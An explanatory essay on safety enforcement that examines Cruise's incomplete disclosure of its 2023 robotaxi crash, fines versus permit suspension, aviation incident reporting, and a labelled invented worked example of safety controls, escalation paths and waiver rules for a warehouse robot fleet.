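| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written crash report with NHTSA that leaves out the dragging |

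Cruise staff had meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Most of them told Quinn Emanuel that they had shown it to the DMV, perhaps with interruptions, but DMV officials said that the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped. An examination of the presenter's computer did not establish which account was right. Either way, the staff didn't mention the dragging, though they knew about it and one of them had called it the "biggest issue candidly" before the NHTSA meeting.

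The company was also still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after its leaders knew otherwise. In a second written report to NHTSA, on 10 October, it said there was nothing to update. A paralegal had prepared the report, and no lawyer seems to have checked it. Cruise did not describe the dragging until its third report, in November, after its majority owner, General Motors (GM), urged it to.

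Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that Cruise had deliberately misled them. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that the report barely covers GM's own discussions. He also thinks the evidence shows that Cruise misled the public and at some point did so intentionally. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, which is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion.

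### The permit and the fines

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV said the cars were unsafe around pedestrians in such situations and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. The fines came the following year. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission in a settlement approved in June 2024, $1.5 million to NHTSA that September and a criminal fine of $500,000 in November. The three payments total about $2.1 million.

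The order of events helps to separate their effects. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground its cars until it had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided to keep them running because they thought there was too little data to justify a shutdown. Three weeks later the DMV made Cruise stop driverless operations in California, and within two days Cruise stopped them across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and the chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut nearly a quarter of its staff.

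Cruise was fined only after it made these changes, so the fines cannot have caused them unless Cruise acted because it expected to be fined. The suspension was probably the main cause, but NHTSA had also opened an investigation a week before it, and Cruise was facing angry city officials and hostile press coverage.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and expected the closure to save more than $1 billion a year. The fines were less than one day of those savings, so they can hardly have influenced the decision. The lost permit probably did, since it interrupted Cruise's main service while Waymo kept growing. But Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash, and GM gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons, so it might have closed the business even if Cruise had kept its permit.

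Suspending Cruise took dangerous cars off the road, which a fine would not have done. It is less clear whether the threat of suspension deters anyone. The DMV could already suspend Cruise before the crash, yet the company's staff said nothing about the dragging, and several were reportedly relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed. If a company weighs the size of a penalty against the chance of being caught, even the loss of a business may not deter people who expect to get away with it. Cruise's leaders also seem to have been thinking mostly about the next day's headlines.

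### Fines and the cost of slower work

Fines for unsafe workplaces are small as well. According to the Senate report on Amazon's warehouses, federal regulators can fine a company at most about $16,000 for a serious violation, and Amazon had received less than $300,000 in fines for more than 50 violations, an average of under $6,000 each.

Slowing the work would cost far more than paying the fines. Amazon's researchers had proposed a limit of 1,940 items per shift for pickers who averaged 2,398. Under that limit, a warehouse with 500 pickers would need about 118 more to handle the same orders. If each cost $45,000 a year in pay and benefits, the extra pickers would cost about $5.3 million a year, as much as 330 maximum fines.

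The company would save some money by having fewer injuries. Suppose the 500 pickers suffer 30 muscle and joint injuries a year and the limit prevents six of them, about what the researchers hoped for. Each injury would have to cost the company nearly $900,000 before the limit paid for itself. A company that considers only money will therefore keep the faster pace, even if the fine is ten times as large.

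This is compatible with the California study, even though inspections there cut injuries without enormous fines. The most likely explanation is that inspectors often find problems that are cheap to correct, such as a missing guard or a blocked exit, and order the employer to correct them. That would also explain why the study found no damage to sales. If cheap repairs produced the 9% fall in injuries, the result gives little reason to expect that an inspection would persuade a company to slow its main operation by a fifth.

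Regulators can make a fine more effective by publicising it. From 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator issued press releases about fines above a certain size. Matthew Johnson, one of the researchers on the California study, compared the effects of fines just above and just below the cut-off. These fines were nearly equal, so any difference in their effects must have come from the publicity. He found in 2020 that one press release improved compliance at other nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

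A settlement can also require safety measures as well as a payment. In December 2024 Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 to end federal cases over ergonomic hazards at ten sites, and to take measures against such hazards across its American warehouses. Those measures could matter more to workers than the payment, provided somebody checks that Amazon carries them out.

### Does punishment silence people?

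Many safety specialists worry that harsher penalties would lead people to hide their mistakes. Cruise's staff made a similar complaint when NHTSA told them it would investigate. In their notes for a meeting, they called such investigations "punitive" and wrote that they had briefed the agency within hours and offered more information. This would have been a strong argument if Cruise had described the dragging in that first briefing, but it had not.

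Aviation provides better evidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks before and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a reporting scheme, but many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes the names before it shares the reports, and has received more than two million.

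That total shows that people will report to a body they trust, but not that they would otherwise have stayed silent. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year, partly because they feared punishment and publicity. In 2001 parliament made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed more than 900 in the following year. Flying in Denmark can't have become 60 times as dangerous, so almost all the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously not have reported.

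The Danish law made reporting compulsory and still allowed penalties for controllers who concealed incidents. Cruise would have done badly under such a rule, because its permit was suspended partly for leaving out information.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots have a personal reason to report dangers because they are on the aircraft, whereas a robotics executive usually isn't in the warehouse. Reports are also useful only if somebody acts on them, and neither NASA's total nor Denmark's increase shows how many accidents the reports prevented.

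### An experiment with robot warehouses

A regulator could answer much of the question by repeating the Gujarat experiment in warehouses and testing its parts separately. It would divide the sites at random into four groups. In two groups, companies would keep choosing their auditors. In the other two, the regulator would assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. One group of each kind would also have surprise rechecks. The regulator's own engineers would then measure the robots' braking distances at every site and compare them with what the auditors had reported.

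If false passes fell as steeply as in Gujarat, from 29% to about 6%, roughly 40 sites in each group would be enough to detect the change. A 9% fall in injuries would take more sites or more time to detect. If sites averaged ten injuries a year, the regulator would need at least 190 sites in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it within a year, and more if injury rates varied widely between sites.

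Regulators could use Johnson's method to measure the effect of suspending permits, since few would suspend them at random. Suppose a company pays a fine if its robots start to brake up to 20 centimetres too late, and must stop using them if the error is larger. Sites with errors of 19 and 21 centimetres are almost equally dangerous, so if the suspended sites repaired their robots sooner and had fewer injuries over the following years than the fined sites, the suspension would be the likely reason. The regulator's engineers would have to take these measurements too, because auditors hired by the companies might record larger errors as 19 centimetres to help them avoid suspension.

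## A worked example: controls for a warehouse robot fleet

The warehouse in this example and its figures are invented. It has 200 mobile robots, which bring containers of goods to workers who pick out the items customers have ordered. It employs 300 workers, 100 of whom are picking at any moment. Software sets their rate, currently 200 items an hour each. The peak season starts in six weeks, so the warehouse has to choose its controls now. The site manager wants to raise the rate to 240 for the season, which would lift output over a 20-hour working day from 400,000 items to 480,000.

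### Hazards and release criteria

The site's safety team starts with a list of hazards:

- A robot is moving at full speed less than 1.71 metres from a person.
- A robot restarts while someone is clearing a jam beside it.
- Stopped robots block a fire exit.
- Workers run across the robots' aisles.
- The software sets a pace that strains backs and shoulders.

A team that considered only collisions would miss the last hazard, even though Amazon's own researchers linked pace to injuries. A faster pace also makes the fourth hazard more likely, and a distance of 1.71 metres is enough only if people walk.

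Customers have already fixed the date of the peak, but nobody has yet fixed a date for the faster rate. The team therefore writes its release criteria in the first week, before there are any results to argue about, and gives the auditor a dated copy. The site may raise the rate only if it passes these tests:

- Each robot approaches a dummy three times, and in all 600 approaches it starts to brake at least 1.71 metres away.
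- While 40 pickers chosen at random try the faster rate for ten shifts, fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who cross a robot aisle move faster than 1.6 metres per second.
- Those 40 pickers make fewer than eight reports of pain or injury. At the old rate, the team would expect four.

A pass would leave a lot of doubt. After 600 clean approaches, the robots could still be braking late once in every 200. The pain test is weaker, because if the faster rate doubles the risk, the site has a 45% chance of passing anyway. Six weeks with 40 pickers provides too little data to be sure, so the site also needs an alarm during the peak.

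The team also decides what will happen if the site fails. The rate will stay at 200, and the sales department, which gets the result two weeks before the peak, will quote longer delivery times. Managers will find it easier to accept a failure if they already know how to cope with it.

### Limits, stops and alarms

A separate safety controller in each robot brakes it when its scanner detects a person within 1.71 metres, and limits its speed to half a metre per second where people cross. The routing software stops robots from waiting near fire exits. The picking software limits the pickers' pace by spacing out the robots, so a supervisor can't talk a picker into working faster than the limit. Only the company's safety director, who works at head office, can change these settings.

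Any worker, including a temporary one, may stop a single robot or one of the site's ten zones without asking permission. The stop calls a leader, as Toyota's andon cord does, but the robots halt at once. The software leaves the lost minutes out of the worker's picking rate. Stopping a zone reduces output by 40 items a minute at the peak rate, so five eight-minute stops a day would reduce daily output by 1,600 items, or 0.3%.

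The pace alarm counts reports of pain and injury across the site, which average three a day. At the seventh report in one day, the software automatically cuts the rate from 240 to 200 for the next 24 hours. Chance alone would cause this about once a month. If the risk doubles, the alarm has a 39% chance of going off on any given day and a 78% chance within three days. The alarm works only if people report pain, so the company must not pay anyone a bonus for a low count.

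The escalation path gives each person a time limit.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot or the zone | Any worker | Immediately | The robot's scanner may still stop it |
| Go to the zone and look | Floor lead, who has no picking target | 2 minutes | The zone stays stopped |
| Withdraw the robot or reopen the zone | Shift safety lead | 10 minutes | The zone stays stopped |
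| Decide whether other robots may have the same fault | Site head of safety | 30 minutes | Robots from the same service batch stop |
| Answer a request to lift a restriction | Company safety director | 4 hours | The restriction stays |

If someone doesn't answer, the restriction stays in place, so a manager who wants the zone back has a reason to find them.

The company's board pays the auditor from a fund that all the company's sites contribute to, and the site manager has no say in who is chosen. Like the engineers who rechecked the Gujarat auditors' readings, the auditor arrives unannounced and repeats the measurements on randomly chosen robots. A regulator or an insurer would be more independent than the board, which also wants orders shipped.

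### Which faults a robot may carry

In a fleet of 200 robots, something is always broken. If every fault stopped a robot, managers would soon start making exceptions, and a technician would have to argue about each one while orders waited. Airlines avoid most of these arguments with a minimum equipment list, which states in advance what faults an aircraft may fly with, under what conditions and for how long.

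According to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), the agency developed the minimum equipment list because not every flight needs every piece of equipment. For example, an aircraft can do without de-icing equipment if it won't meet ice. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work. Each airline bases its list on a master list for the aircraft type, and may make it stricter but not looser. The FAA rejects vague conditions such as "as required".

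An airline must repair a category B fault within three days, a category C fault within ten and a category D fault within 120, not counting the day of discovery. Each category A fault has its own limit. The airline may extend a B or C limit once on its own authority, by no more than the original period, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. The FAA can withdraw this privilege from an airline that abuses it. Supervisors must also review how many postponed repairs each aircraft has and why any are late.

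The list clearly moves the decision away from the departure gate, though it is hard to say how many accidents it prevents because airlines follow many other safety rules. The warehouse can copy the list with a short table.

| Fault | May the robot run? | Repair within |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanner, brakes or stop button | No | Before it moves again |
| Navigation camera | Yes, at half speed | 3 days |
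| Warning light | Yes, away from pedestrian crossings | 10 days |
| Worn battery | Yes | 120 days |

A robot stops if it has any fault not on the list or two faults that are on it, because a robot that can't see well and has no warning light is more dangerous than one with either fault alone.

### Testing attention with false threats

Robots sometimes stop for no obvious reason, and two people in the control room check the camera images before restarting them. Each person checks about 250 images a shift, and almost none show anyone in danger. Airport baggage screeners also rarely see a real threat. Many airports project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and tell the screener straight away whether the threat was a test. The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, cite a 1964 discussion of it for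 radar monitors and industrial inspection.

The tests do measure attention. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests from 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did better on the false threats also did better when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which takes about 170 tests by their formula.

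Airports also hope the tests keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often, but this study did not test that. The effect may be weaker if screeners can recognise the fakes. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged 34% of the images artificial or unrealistic in some way. The figure was 8% when the fake item appeared in a bag and 65% when it lay among loose items in a tray.

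The warehouse tests reviewers by inserting recorded images of people, such as someone kneeling behind a shelf, into 2% of its checks. A wrong answer on one of these tests does not move a robot. At five tests a shift and five shifts a week, each reviewer reaches 100 tests in four weeks but needs nearly seven weeks to reach 170. By the peak, the site can therefore use the scores to decide what training to offer, but not to discipline anyone.

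The site also uses the EU's limit for baggage screeners, 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study in which busy screeners began to miss more after ten minutes.

### Who may set a rule aside

Before the Challenger accident, the manager of the booster project waived his own launch constraint flight after flight. After NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent technical authority with the sole power to grant waivers from technical standards. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen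 Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

NASA's *NPR 7120.5*, its rulebook for space flight projects, describes the system that followed. Technical authorities get their funding from outside the project and must agree before the project accepts a remaining safety risk. The people who would bear the risk must also formally consent. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. But a project manager may "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues, which could make the appeal pointless.

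The authority has a mixed record. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, both men crossed out the statement of agreement above their signatures and wrote down their reasons. They did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Harwood reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006) that it was the first shuttle flight with a system NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". Discovery returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence about the risk. The authority did not stop the launch, but it forced the head of the agency to make the decision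 openly.

NASA did less to protect dissent before and during the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which suffered thruster failures and returned without its two astronauts. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some staff felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the launch was scheduled to be less than six months away. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) quotes Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, as saying that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

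An independent authority can also become less independent over time. NASA's safety panel warned in February that staff losses and uncertain budgets could weaken its oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). In May NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, who oversees the directors of its centres, was also serving as chief engineer. NASA says this ensures autonomy in engineering decisions, but one person now holds two of the posts a dissenting engineer could appeal to before reaching the Administrator.

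The warehouse's waiver rule borrows from both NASA and the airlines:

> Only the company's safety director, who has no output target or output bonus, may grant a waiver. The site manager must ask in writing, and a representative of the workers who would bear the risk must consent. Nobody may waive the scanners, the brakes, the stop buttons or the right to stop. The restriction stays in force until the director answers. A waiver expires after 72 hours. The director may renew it once, for up to 72 hours, and the renewal counts as a new waiver. The site manager tells the affected workers before the waiver takes effect, and the director tells the auditor and the board within 24 hours. A third waiver within 30 days halts the robots in every zone the three waivers cover until the auditor has reviewed all three waivers. The chief executive may overrule a refusal only by signing the waiver personally.

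The restriction stays in force during a dispute, so the manager can't go ahead in the hope of winning it. Counting waivers gives the manager a reason to save them for real emergencies. But a manager who has already used two may be tempted to break the rule without asking, so the auditor has to compare the waivers with the robots' logs.

### Wednesday of the peak week

The site passes its tests, and the rate goes up to 240. At that rate the robots have no spare capacity, so each one accounts for about 120 items an hour. The warehouse opens at 6 a.m. on Wednesday and closes at 2 a.m.

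| Time | What happens | Did the control hold? | Items lost on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | One robot's navigation camera fails, and the robot continues at half speed | Yes, the fault list settles it | 300 |
| 11:00 a.m. | A picker sees a second robot brake late and stops the zone; the floor lead takes nine minutes to arrive because a manager has sent them to pack boxes | The stop rule holds, but the escalation path bends | 600 |
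| 11:15 a.m. | The shift safety lead finds a faulty scanner, withdraws the robot and reopens the zone | Yes | 330 |
| 11:30 a.m. | The head of safety stops 12 robots from the same service batch for an hour; all pass their tests | Yes, though it finds nothing | 1,440 |
| 2:00 p.m. | The seventh report of pain or injury arrives, and the software cuts the rate to 200 | Yes | 48,000 |
| 2:20 p.m. | The site manager asks for a waiver | The slower rate stays in force | Counted above |
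| 3:30 p.m. | The safety director refuses | Yes | Counted above |
| 8:00 p.m. | A control room reviewer who has gone 50 minutes without a break misses two of five test images | The 20-minute limit bends, and the test draws attention to it | None |

The site loses 50,670 items, or nearly 11% of the day's planned output, and about 95% of the loss comes from the slower picking rate. The two robot failures add little to the loss, partly because slower pickers need fewer robots, so the site has spare robots after 2 p.m. Managers can be strict about scanners without losing much output. They will put most of their pressure on the pace limit, which reduces output by another 32,000 items on Thursday before the limit ends.

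The manager argues that seven reports could be bad luck, since the alarm goes off by chance about once a month. But the seventh report came eight hours into a 20-hour day. At the usual rate, the expected number of reports by then is 1.2, and the chance of seven or more is about 1 in 4,000. Something else might explain the rise, such as a morning briefing that urged people to report pain. The manager has no evidence of that, so the director refuses.

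The main weakness of separating safety from production is that a director with no output target can refuse every request without personal consequence. The board should therefore review refusals as well as waivers. The opposite danger is that the chief executive signs the waiver, as Griffin in effect did in 2006. The workers would then know who had made the decision, but they would be no less likely to injure their backs.

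Small staffing decisions that looked sensible at the time weakened the controls. Sending the floor lead to pack boxes kept the zone closed for seven extra minutes, which reduced output by 280 items. The reviewer's two misses may be chance, since someone who normally misses one test in ten would miss at least two out of five about 8% of the time. The site should restore the 20-minute limit without blaming the reviewer.

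The site could also have made the pace limit much cheaper by hiring more pickers. With 120 pickers instead of 100, it would have reached 24,000 items an hour at the old rate of 200 each. At $25 an hour, 20 extra pickers for 20 hours would have cost $10,000 a day, or 12.5 cents for each of the 80,000 extra items. If there was room for them to work, the manager should have hired them in the six weeks before the peak.

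### Five measures of decay

A single delay by a floor lead is a minor problem, but if the delays recur every December, the lead no longer works as a control. Qin and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a robot system responds to a human override and how long people take to intervene after a problem is escalated. The warehouse can track both, along with four other measures.

| Measure | Value in a normal month | Sign of decay |
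|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Robots halt within a second, and the floor lead arrives within 2 minutes in 95% of cases | Either one gets slower, especially in busy weeks |
| Stops later upheld | A check confirms a danger in 40% of stops | The share rises while the number of stops falls |
| Overdue fixes | 1% of listed faults pass their repair limit | The share rises, or extensions become routine |
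| Waiver requests refused | One in three | The director refuses none |
| Reports of pain for each injury that needs a doctor | 20 | Reports fall but injuries don't |

The second measure is easy to misread because the share of stops upheld can rise while workers catch fewer dangers. Suppose workers normally stop a robot or a zone 40 times a month, and 16 of those stops turn out to be justified. A supervisor then starts complaining about false alarms, and the next month workers make only ten stops, nine of them justified. The share upheld has risen from 40% to 90%, but workers have caught nine dangers instead of 16, and the other seven are probably still there.

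Managers could improve any of these figures without making the site safer, for instance by recording an overdue fault as a new one. The auditor should therefore calculate them from the original logs, and nobody's bonus should depend on them. The auditor should also compare peak weeks with quiet ones, because a yearly average could hide the fact that a floor lead takes two minutes to arrive in May and nine in December.
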